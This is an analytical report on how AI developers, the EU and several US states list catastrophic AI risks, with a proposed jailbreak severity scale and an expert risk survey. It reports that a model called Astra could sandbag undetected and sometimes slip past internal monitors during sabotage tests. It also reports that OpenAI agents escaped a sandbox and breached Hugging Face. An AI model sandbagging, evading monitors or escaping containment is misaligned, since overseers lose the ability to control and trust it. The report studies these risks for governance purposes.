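The clearest case for a revision is OpenAI's research categories. In 2025 the company said it wasn't tracking them because its threat models and tests were immature. By September 2026 it had results, which it reported in the Astra system card. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These behaviors closely match two of the research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and says that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Even so, immature testing is now a weaker reason for leaving these hazards off the main list.

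OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports the same conclusion. OpenAI has no tracked category for models that exceed their authority, but it delayed a flagship product over this problem. Its list of tracked categories seems not to have kept up with the risks the company acts on.

### Learning or reacting

One could object that none of this is learning, because people pay attention to whatever went wrong last, and a company under investigation has a strong reason to be seen fixing it. On this view, OpenAI isolated its networks because its agents had just escaped through one, and a different accident would have led to different reforms.

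OpenAI denies that it was only reacting. According to the Free Press Journal, the company says the measures were part of a wider tightening as models grew more capable. OpenAI would say this whether or not it was true, but the dates partly support it. The company had listed cyber attack since 2023 and planned for High models in December 2025, and its tests of Astra would have required stricter security in August even without the breach.

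The best evidence of learning is that OpenAI gave up the belief that a sandbox could be enough on its own. Its 2025 framework described several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The company could argue, for example, that the model wasn't capable of acting alone, that it reliably followed instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it, or that its environment gave it no means of doing damage. Mowshowitz quotes the rule that "one or more" of these would do for each route to harm, so a good enough sandbox could suffice. In November OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now expects other layers to help if one fails. That lesson would apply to many accidents unlike the one in July, but it is about safeguards and doesn't settle which hazards belong on the list.

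A single incident can also be very informative, so a large response to it may be justified. Suppose a company had been unsure whether the chance that its agents would break into an outside organisation in a given year was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. One breach that year would multiply the odds that the higher figure was correct by 50. By contrast, a decade without a biological attack would barely change the company's estimate of that risk. Companies can learn about agents escaping much faster than about biological weapons, because agents escape often enough for the incidents to be counted.

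But they learn mostly about the first step this way. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to escape and then to cause enormous harm. If a company puts the yearly chance of an escape at 1 in 100, and the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is one in a million a year. If it then discovers that an escape is almost certain each year, the overall risk rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. But the company has learned nothing about the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, which determines whether the hazard belongs in a framework about severe harm.

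The July breach is only weak evidence about that number. The harm it caused was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If METR is right about the motive, the agents had little reason to cause wider damage. That is mildly reassuring about those agents, but it is little guide to how a more capable model with a different task would behave. A company could therefore take the incident very seriously and still reasonably disagree with others about where loss of control ranks.

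There is little sign so far that other hazards are getting less attention, as we would expect if attention followed the latest event. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card still has separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. Spending would be better evidence than the sections of a system card, because a company can keep a section on a hazard while moving its best people to other work, but no developer publishes its safety spending by hazard.

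### A rating for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The scale covers only cyber attacks. People can cite it as evidence that companies are learning or that they are just reacting to events.

The scale, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy…* describes it, has four parts:

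| What the rater scores | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no better than existing tools or models | about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for one action or target | works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | needs an expert to steer it | a novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs great expense or special access | anyone can look it up |

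The scores feed into measures of severity and likelihood, which together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that only lets people do what they already could scores nothing on this scale, even if anyone can find it and it works for many kinds of attack. The proposal is a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

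The industry has tried to score likelihood here, which it has rarely done elsewhere, and this supports the learning account. The Forum's general guidance on choosing risks allows very unlikely ones, but here the Forum considers how easily an attacker could find and use a method. Companies can try this for cyber attacks because they regularly see new jailbreaks and can check what each one does. The laboratory trial showed that this would be much harder for biology.

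The scale's history favours the other account. Tom's Hardware found the proposal strikingly similar to a draft Anthropic had published in July, although it could not confirm a connection. Anthropic released that draft as it brought back Claude Fable 5 after what Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls a "brief export-control-driven suspension". Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies helping to write the draft. The suspension gave Anthropic an urgent commercial reason to want a way to show how serious a given jailbreak was, and the draft dealt with the kind of jailbreak then in the news.

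The scale would also not have helped with the summer's worst incident. Nobody jailbroke the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had lowered their refusals itself. The scale covers misuse by outsiders, but the problem in July was the model's own behaviour inside the company. If the industry had simply been reacting to the most recent disaster, it would probably have produced a scale for escapes. Companies seem to have standardised the part of the problem they could already measure when an event made it urgent, so both accounts are partly right.

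The moving baseline is a more serious flaw. The rating compares each jailbreak with the tools and models available at the time, so the same method could score 3 for capability gain in 2026 and 0 in 2028, even if an attacker could do just as much with it. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but misleading as a record of danger, because the scores could fall year after year while attacks got worse. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem. The Forum does say that a jailbreak rated 0 may still be harmful and that companies should deal with it through their ordinary processes.

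### Wider concerns

The incidents have added to the risks the companies worry about. Most of the early thresholds were about outsiders who might misuse a released model. OpenAI now treats its own training runs and tests as possible sources of serious harm, and a new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In a policy statement the following month, it called for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when development should slow down or stop. The statement also covers biological threats, so the new concern has not replaced the older one.

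This broadening is what we might expect when the evidence concerns a hazard that people had underrated. Incidents can show that a danger is real much more easily than they can show that one is imaginary, so a company that learns mainly from accidents will tend to accumulate concerns unless it has a way to drop old ones.

OpenAI named loss of control as a risk category in May 2026, about two months before the breach, but only in its document for regulators. Its own framework still had no such category in November.

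## The risk lists written into law in Europe and the United States

By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all had texts naming the severe AI risks that developers must assess. There are only two distinct lists, because the three states share one definition almost word for word. A company can drop a hazard from its own framework when its tests are inconclusive or its priorities change, but it can't change a legal list. The law could therefore make companies' lists more alike even if nobody had learned anything about which hazards matter most.

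### Europe's four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. It specifies four:

1. **CBRN.** The model could enable attacks or accidents with these weapons, for example by making them much easier to develop.
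2. **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code names self-improvement and autonomous AI research as possible causes.
3. **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

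A company that signs this chapter must assess all four and also look for other risks. The search starts from five very broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, threats to non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The company then keeps the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. It might leave out fake intimate images because much weaker models can already make them.

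This formally fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks, which scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, but it may not have changed much in practice. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes several structured processes for identifying risks, with input from outside experts and governments, yet it lists exactly the four categories that the Code specifies. The search may have found nothing else worth adding, but a company that treated the required list as complete would have published the same categories.

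The Code is also stricter about the four specified risks. A company must define measurable capability levels for them, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may choose another way of deciding what is acceptable for any other risk that capability levels don't suit. OpenAI's document has no such levels for manipulation, one of the four, so it seems to fall short of the Code here. But the document is only a public summary, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, is entitled to see the full version.

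### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the amount of harm. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also come about because the model is doing one of three things:

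1. giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks but does not say how probable a risk has to be. It also excludes information already public in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). That limit is a sensible guard against a gradual rise in accepted risk, because a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

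New York's original bill used a different definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a much wider range of crimes, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An earlier draft of California's bill had also used a figure of 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. After negotiations, New York repealed its own text and adopted California's definition. The governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

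Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2028, the Act requires large developers to publish a framework and hire independent auditors to check their compliance every year.

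### An election campaign with no deaths

Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to hold deceptive conversations with millions of voters, and this changes the result of a national election. Nobody dies and no property is damaged.

The campaign clearly falls under harmful manipulation in the EU Code, which mentions harm to democratic processes and sets no minimum number of casualties. The state laws do not cover it, because it causes none of the harm they specify and helping people deceive voters is not one of the three routes. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, likewise says that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe more than on immediate risks such as misinformation.

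Whether the state laws list a risk depends a lot on the route to the harm, as a different example shows. In the table, "yes" means that the list would include a foreseeable and material risk of the event.

| Event | EU Code's four risks | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A group uses a model to swing an election, and nobody dies | yes | no |
| The same campaign leads to a riot that kills 60 people | yes | probably not, because the model takes none of the three routes |
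| A model escapes its developer's control and runs the campaign itself, and nobody dies | yes | no, because there is too little harm |
| The escaped model's campaign leads to a riot that kills 60 people | yes | possibly, if the model contributed materially and this counts as a single incident |
| A hacker uses a model to attack many hospitals and closely supervises it, and 60 patients die | yes | probably not |
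| A model attacks the same hospitals without meaningful supervision, and 60 patients die | yes | yes |

The hospital examples are more worrying than the election ones. Most companies' cyber thresholds mainly cover people who use a model to attack others. But the state laws' cyber provision applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a closely supervised attack could kill just as many people. A court might decide that a hacker who merely approves each step isn't providing meaningful oversight, so the provision would still apply. Even so, "cyberattack" covers much less in these laws than in most company frameworks.

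The states' definition also covers a single incident in which a model, acting on its own, steals more than $1 billion by deception.

### Why companies keep two documents

The campaign in the election example counts under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework but does not belong to any tracked category in its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

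OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in places joins the Californian and European definitions together. Its loss-of-control category combines the EU's concern about models that people can't direct or shut down with California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, whereas the company says it will use the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach.

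Since version 3, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has covered only the catastrophic risks that the company gives the highest priority. Other documents cover further legal duties.

One practical reason to do this is that the definitions differ widely. A model that might help somebody kill 200 people would meet the states' threshold for harm but fall far short of the thousands of deaths or serious injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The states' financial threshold is also at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

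State law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue, but no company wants a public finding that it broke its own safety rules. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise regulators only what the law requires, and to put more ambitious or experimental commitments elsewhere.

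A company that keeps its internal risk list in a separate document from the one the law requires can revise the internal list as evidence comes in and still meet its legal duties. If it had only one list, the legislature's categories might replace its own judgement.

The disadvantage is that the rules on explaining changes may apply to the wrong document. All three states require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog that gives reasons. But OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so it presumably wouldn't have to give California a reason for removing a category from the Preparedness Framework.

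### The companies that declined the Code

The European Commission (2025) says that companies can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Most leading American developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, arguing that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach.

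We can infer little from these refusals about which hazards the companies take seriously. Meta objected to the Code as a whole, and xAI accepted the chapter that contains the four risks. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Signing the Code also doesn't reliably predict which risks a company puts on its own list. Anthropic signed, but its Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for manipulation. Meta didn't sign, yet it added loss of control to its framework in 2026. The Code can't have required that addition, but California's law may have encouraged it, since the law covers models that evade control.

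### Alike by law

The overlap between the three states' lists is 1, the highest possible score, because New York and Illinois copied California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of New York's original text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states now use the same core template.

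The states had reasons to copy that have little to do with how dangerous each hazard is. A developer can comply more easily with one definition than with three. The states also wanted to fill a gap left by the federal government. Before signing the Illinois bill, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

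The overlap between the EU and state lists is harder to measure because it depends on whether the states' second route, autonomous crime, counts as cyber attack. If it does, the states share three of four categories with the EU and lack only manipulation. If it is treated as different from helping people carry out cyber attacks, they share two of five.

None of the legal texts includes a finding that these hazards are the most likely. California's legislature cites "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also mentions testimony and an expert report on frontier AI, but the law gives no estimate of how probable each hazard is and no reason for choosing 50 casualties. New York halved its own figure as part of aligning its law with California's.

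The EU Code's drafters say they took international approaches into account. California and New York both note that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. The companies' early lists therefore helped shape the laws that now influence what they publish. The two states also require each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which pushes companies further toward similar frameworks.

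Legal duties could still produce better evidence later. The EU Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk they identify. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had published such estimates. Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model before its release. If several companies estimate the same risk, officials can compare their reasoning, even if the public can't.

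The states' incident reports may be less useful, because the states set a high bar for what developers must report. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without causing such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and does not come from a test designed to provoke it. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a hacking test, so it may not have qualified.

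The Code is better on this point. It tells companies to take near misses into account, and to reassess their frameworks if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks. The EU is therefore more likely to learn from near misses.

### Who can change the lists

A legal list can improve only if somebody has the job of reconsidering it. The rules differ a great deal:

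| List | Procedure for review | Could it change the hazards? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years | yes | no change to the four risks appears to have followed |
| California | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027 | no, the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to | first report not yet due |
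| New York | A new office reports every year from 1 January 2028 and may recommend changes to the law | yes, if the legislature agrees | none yet |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency reports every year, first by 1 January 2029, and may recommend changes | yes, if the legislature agrees | none yet |

California's legislature can amend its law at any time, but the law doesn't provide for regular review of the hazards it lists. This matters more now that two other states have copied the definition. New York's office can make rules to implement that state's law and can consider extra reporting requirements, but these powers probably don't allow it to add a fourth route to catastrophe.

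The EU's procedure is more flexible because companies must search for additional risks, so a new hazard can get attention before anyone rewrites the Code. Removing a risk from the list is harder. If strong evidence showed that manipulation was a minor problem, signatories would still have to assess it until the Code changed, though they could do less work on it because the Code allows scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

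Reviews also need people who notice when the list is out of date. The chairs of the Code's drafting group warned that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI, in a statement published with the Code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They said the office's staff were excellent but few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow these trends. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit, and emergency updates to the Code in very rare cases.

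### A fixed list or a frozen guess

A fixed common list stops a company from quietly dropping a hazard just as its models become dangerous. Without the EU's list, for example, OpenAI would probably have left out persuasion. A common list also lets outsiders compare companies, since developers that must assess the same risk each have to show how they did it. Companies would also find it easier to plan for a stable list than for one that changed with every new study.

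The main objection is that lawmakers wrote these lists when the evidence was still very poor. If another hazard turned out to be worse, California would have to amend its law, and the other states would have to make the same change to keep their definitions consistent. The benefit of a shared definition would then be a reason not to correct it.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the laws set minimum lists. Companies can track other hazards, and the EU Code requires signatories to look for them. But staff time is limited, so a company that must produce tests and reports for four named risks may do less to look for a fifth, particularly if nobody checks how hard it looked.

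A mandatory list can also create paperwork without adding much protection, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests. The Code can require a company to define capability levels, but that doesn't give the company a good way to measure them.

Others have criticised the Code for focusing on too few risks. In March 2025, while the Code was still in draft, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commissioner responsible for technology, objected that the Code would narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. It mentioned election manipulation, discrimination and restrictions on the freedom of information. The final Code made manipulation one of its four required risks, but left discrimination and freedom of expression to the companies' wider search for other risks. For people who care most about those harms, their absence from the required list is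 a bigger problem than the possibility that the list will not be updated.

A short required list seems worth having, provided that the open search and the reviews work. The EU's written rules come closest to this. The US states have a clearer threshold for harm, but there is no obvious reason why a cyberattack that kills 60 people should matter less because a person supervised it. That looks like an early drafting choice that a scheduled review should reconsider.

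### A shorter list for the United States and China

An agreement between rival governments would probably have to cover fewer hazards than the EU Code. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, made the best-known proposal at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They suggested five "red lines", under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people overseeing them.

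Like the American state laws, this list leaves out political manipulation. The omission makes agreement easier, since the two governments disagree sharply about what counts as acceptable political influence. Governments can agree on a danger because it threatens them both equally and leave out a greater one because they disagree about who is responsible, so a hazard's place on a shared list is poor evidence of its importance.

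The United States and China have agreed on less than the scientists proposed. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have published a common list of extreme risks. The incident channel may lead them towards one, because officials will need some shared idea of which incidents are serious enough to report.

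## What 272 experts judged most likely to cause catastrophe

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States wrote their lists without estimating how likely each hazard was. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected such estimates from 272 experts for 24 kinds of AI risk. They published the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The ranking is a useful but rough outside check on the companies' lists, and the experts agreed on less than the headline figures suggest.

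### The panel and the method

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, but mostly from Europe and North America. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

The researchers used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent participants, and the written reasons help people notice when they disagree only because they understood a question differently. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

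The 24 categories came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. The categories include toxic content, loss of privacy, unemployment, environmental harm and misaligned AI. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people could rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 could rate environmental harm.

For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was in the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

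### The estimates

On current trends, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 categories. With better mitigation, the average estimate was still above 10 per cent for five categories and above 5 per cent for all 24. The table compares the main results with the twelve company frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey.

| Category | Chance of catastrophe, current trends | With mitigation | Company frameworks |
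|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | all twelve cover some part |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% | ten cover both, two cover one |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | none |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | five cover some form of loss of control |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | none |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | none |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% | none |
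| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% | none |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers models that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons, hack, or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Weapons and cyber attacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

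The order at the top is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. They run from about 17 to 26 per cent for dangerous capabilities, 15 to 27 for weapons and cyber attacks, and 12 to 25 for concentration of power. The 10 per cent line is only a convenient reference point, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so it matters little that unemployment ended up just above it and misaligned AI just below.

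The study ranks its official top five by a different measure, average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyber attacks all scored 3.49, followed by concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Average severity is a poor guide to expected harm, because each step on the scale can mean a thousandfold or greater increase in deaths. A hazard certain to kill 50 people would score 3. A hazard with a 20 per cent chance of killing a million people, and otherwise harmless, would score only 1.8, although its expected death toll is 4,000 times higher.

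As a result, false information made the top five and misaligned AI did not, even though the panel thought misaligned AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is the better column for readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes.

### How far the experts agreed

The researchers also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of the panel chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 per cent, then large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each category 12.5 per cent, so the experts agreed only to a limited extent.

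Experts tended to agree that a typical outcome would be "substantial" harm, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent, while the panel's average was about 14 per cent.

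An average can hide this kind of split. If eight experts say 5 per cent and two say 80, the average is 20 per cent, even though most of them think the risk is far lower. So the finding that 18 risks reach 10 per cent doesn't mean that most experts put each of those risks that high.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the estimates moved between rounds of their Delphi study, which would have helped show whether the experts converged as they learned from one another. In the written comments, one expert revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading what others had written, while another stood by their estimates on overreliance. Later rounds came with people's previous answers already filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Because 58 people did not complete all three rounds, the spread of estimates could also have changed without anyone changing their mind.

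### What the companies' lists match and miss

The frameworks cover the two hazards that the experts judged most likely to cause catastrophe. This is some evidence that their lists of hazards are accurate. It is better evidence than the companies' agreement with one another, because most of the panel had no product to sell. But the panel was not entirely independent of the frameworks. For example, it included a researcher from SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework.

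The survey's categories also match those in the company frameworks less closely than their labels suggest. The survey's weapons category includes autonomous weapons, such as military drones that choose their own targets, which the frameworks generally leave out. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of those. The category also combines biological weapons with cyber attacks, so the results don't show which of the two is more pressing. The survey doesn't rank AI research automation separately because it includes it among many dangerous capabilities.

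The companies' lists partly match the experts' ranking on misaligned AI. They have moved closer to that ranking since METR's survey, as Meta and Anthropic have added misaligned AI or something close to it.

The study's top five risks by severity and the five that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigation together fall into seven categories. The frameworks cover two of these and leave out concentration of power, competitive dynamics, false information, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

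Concentration of power is the most striking omission, because the experts ranked it near the top for severity, for the chance of catastrophe and among their greatest worries. The panel defined it as AI giving wealth and control to a few groups, especially those that own the most powerful systems, which include the companies that write the frameworks.

### Whether the gaps are mistakes

A framework relies on testing models for dangerous abilities, which works best for the sudden, severe harms that the Frontier Model Forum's criteria favour. Even a very serious risk can be a bad fit for this approach, so companies whose frameworks omit most of the worst risks aren't necessarily ignoring them.

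Each gap has a different explanation:

- **Environmental harm** depends on how much electricity, water and hardware a company uses, and where they come from. A test of what a model can do would reveal little about this. Planning authorities and energy regulators have more suitable tools.
- **Unemployment** can result from exactly the abilities that customers pay for. One panel member compared developers to the makers of solar panels, who are not responsible for finding new jobs for coal miners. On this view the duty falls on employers, unions and governments.
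- **False information**, as the panel defined it, is inadvertent. It results from a model's lack of ability, so a threshold that triggers when a model becomes too capable would be an odd remedy. Developers can make their models more accurate, and already have commercial reasons to do so.
- **Competitive dynamics** are a cause of harm more than a kind of harm. If a race leads a company to release a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, a good threshold for biological weapons may still prevent the disaster.

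These explanations are reasonable, so a long list of gaps isn't by itself evidence of bad priorities. Saeri and colleagues largely agree. They argue that safeguards on models cannot resolve the structural risks, which they assign to measures such as competition policy and labour protections.

The case for leaving out concentration of power is weaker. A competition authority is better placed than a developer to judge whether the developer has become too powerful, since few companies would volunteer to limit their own success. But part of the risk depends on the model, and measures to address that part would fit quite well into a framework. A developer could test whether its model would help a small group monitor dissidents or rig an election, and could limit what its own executives can ask it to do.

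The experts do not seem to have thought that the hazards companies chose for their frameworks were unusually easy to reduce, so the survey offers little support for defending the frameworks on that ground. Mitigation cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and nine for weapons and cyber attacks, but those risks started out highest and so had the most room to fall. In proportion, the estimates fell by a little over 40 per cent for both, by nearly 40 per cent for concentration of power, and by almost 60 per cent for competitive dynamics, which no framework covers. The experts were also judging what governments and companies could do together, so their answers are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve alone.

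### Risks without an owner

Dividing the work between institutions only helps if the other institutions do their part. In an article about the study, the trade publication TechTarget argues that cyber attacks and weapons get attention because they fit existing security policy and officials can easily see who is responsible for them. Its example is an American executive order on early government access to advanced models, which followed a scare about an Anthropic model's hacking ability. By contrast, the concentration of power and the effects on jobs rarely have a single point of failure or anyone clearly responsible for them.

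Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panel member whose company sells AI governance software, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model could still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire. He has a commercial interest in a broader view of governance, but his example is a good one, because a company could pass every test in its framework and still sell a product that does a lot of harm.

Saeri and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for a situation in which many people share responsibility and so nobody really holds it. Maynard's "orphan risks" are the same problem seen from inside the companies. For most of the 24 risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. The researchers worry that the two groups could weaken together, because competition puts cautious developers at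 a disadvantage and so gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

The laws passed so far partly support this worry. The American state laws cover much the same hazards the companies had already chosen, and the EU Code relies on each company's wider search for risks to identify concentration of power. Ordinary competition, employment and environmental law still applies, so these risks aren't wholly unregulated. But legislators wrote most of that law before AI was a widespread concern, and it is far from clear that it would prevent a catastrophe.

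MIT FutureTech's summary of its research, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recommends enforceable rules, international coordination and structural reform alongside technical safeguards. This seems a better response to the gaps than asking each developer to add five more categories to its framework. A company that had to write a threshold for unemployment would probably produce something as thin as OpenAI's section on manipulation. But critics are right that leaving these risks to others is reasonable only if someone else has accepted responsibility for them.

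### How much weight the numbers can bear

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. People who think AI risk is overblown are less likely to work on it or to answer a long survey about it. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other panelists came through professional networks or put themselves forward.

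If every expert exaggerated equally, the percentages would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. But different people rated different risks, and each may have been especially worried about their own subject. If weapons specialists tripled the true risk while environmental specialists estimated theirs correctly, weapons could look much worse than environmental harm even if the two were about equal. The question about top concerns avoids some of this problem because everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyber attacks also came near the top on that question, as did concentration of power, which makes their high rankings more credible.

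The categories also overlap. A rushed release that leads to a biological attack could count under competitive dynamics, failure of governance, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers therefore warn against combining the estimates into one figure, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if all 18 described the same event. The survey does not show where between these figures the true chance lies.

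The absolute numbers are the most doubtful. Few people have a record of correctly predicting catastrophes, because there have been so few. In earlier forecasting research, subject specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but the tournaments counted only events with roughly 800 million deaths or more, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the experts'.

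Saeri and colleagues say that their results are consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a wide range, since 20 per cent is within an order of magnitude of 2 per cent. The forecasting question they cite also counts an AI disaster that kills only a thousand people.

The estimates are also somewhat old, since the last round closed in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The experts might rank misaligned AI higher if asked again, or they might conclude from the limited damage that such incidents are easier to contain than they had feared. An annual survey would show which, and would be a much better test of whether experts learn than three rounds in one autumn.

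### An objection to the word "catastrophe"

One panel member thought the question about unemployment was "severely flawed". If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the losses would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if AI had made almost everyone better off. The expert's objection was that a large total loss, even one that involves real suffering, does not show that society has suffered a catastrophe.

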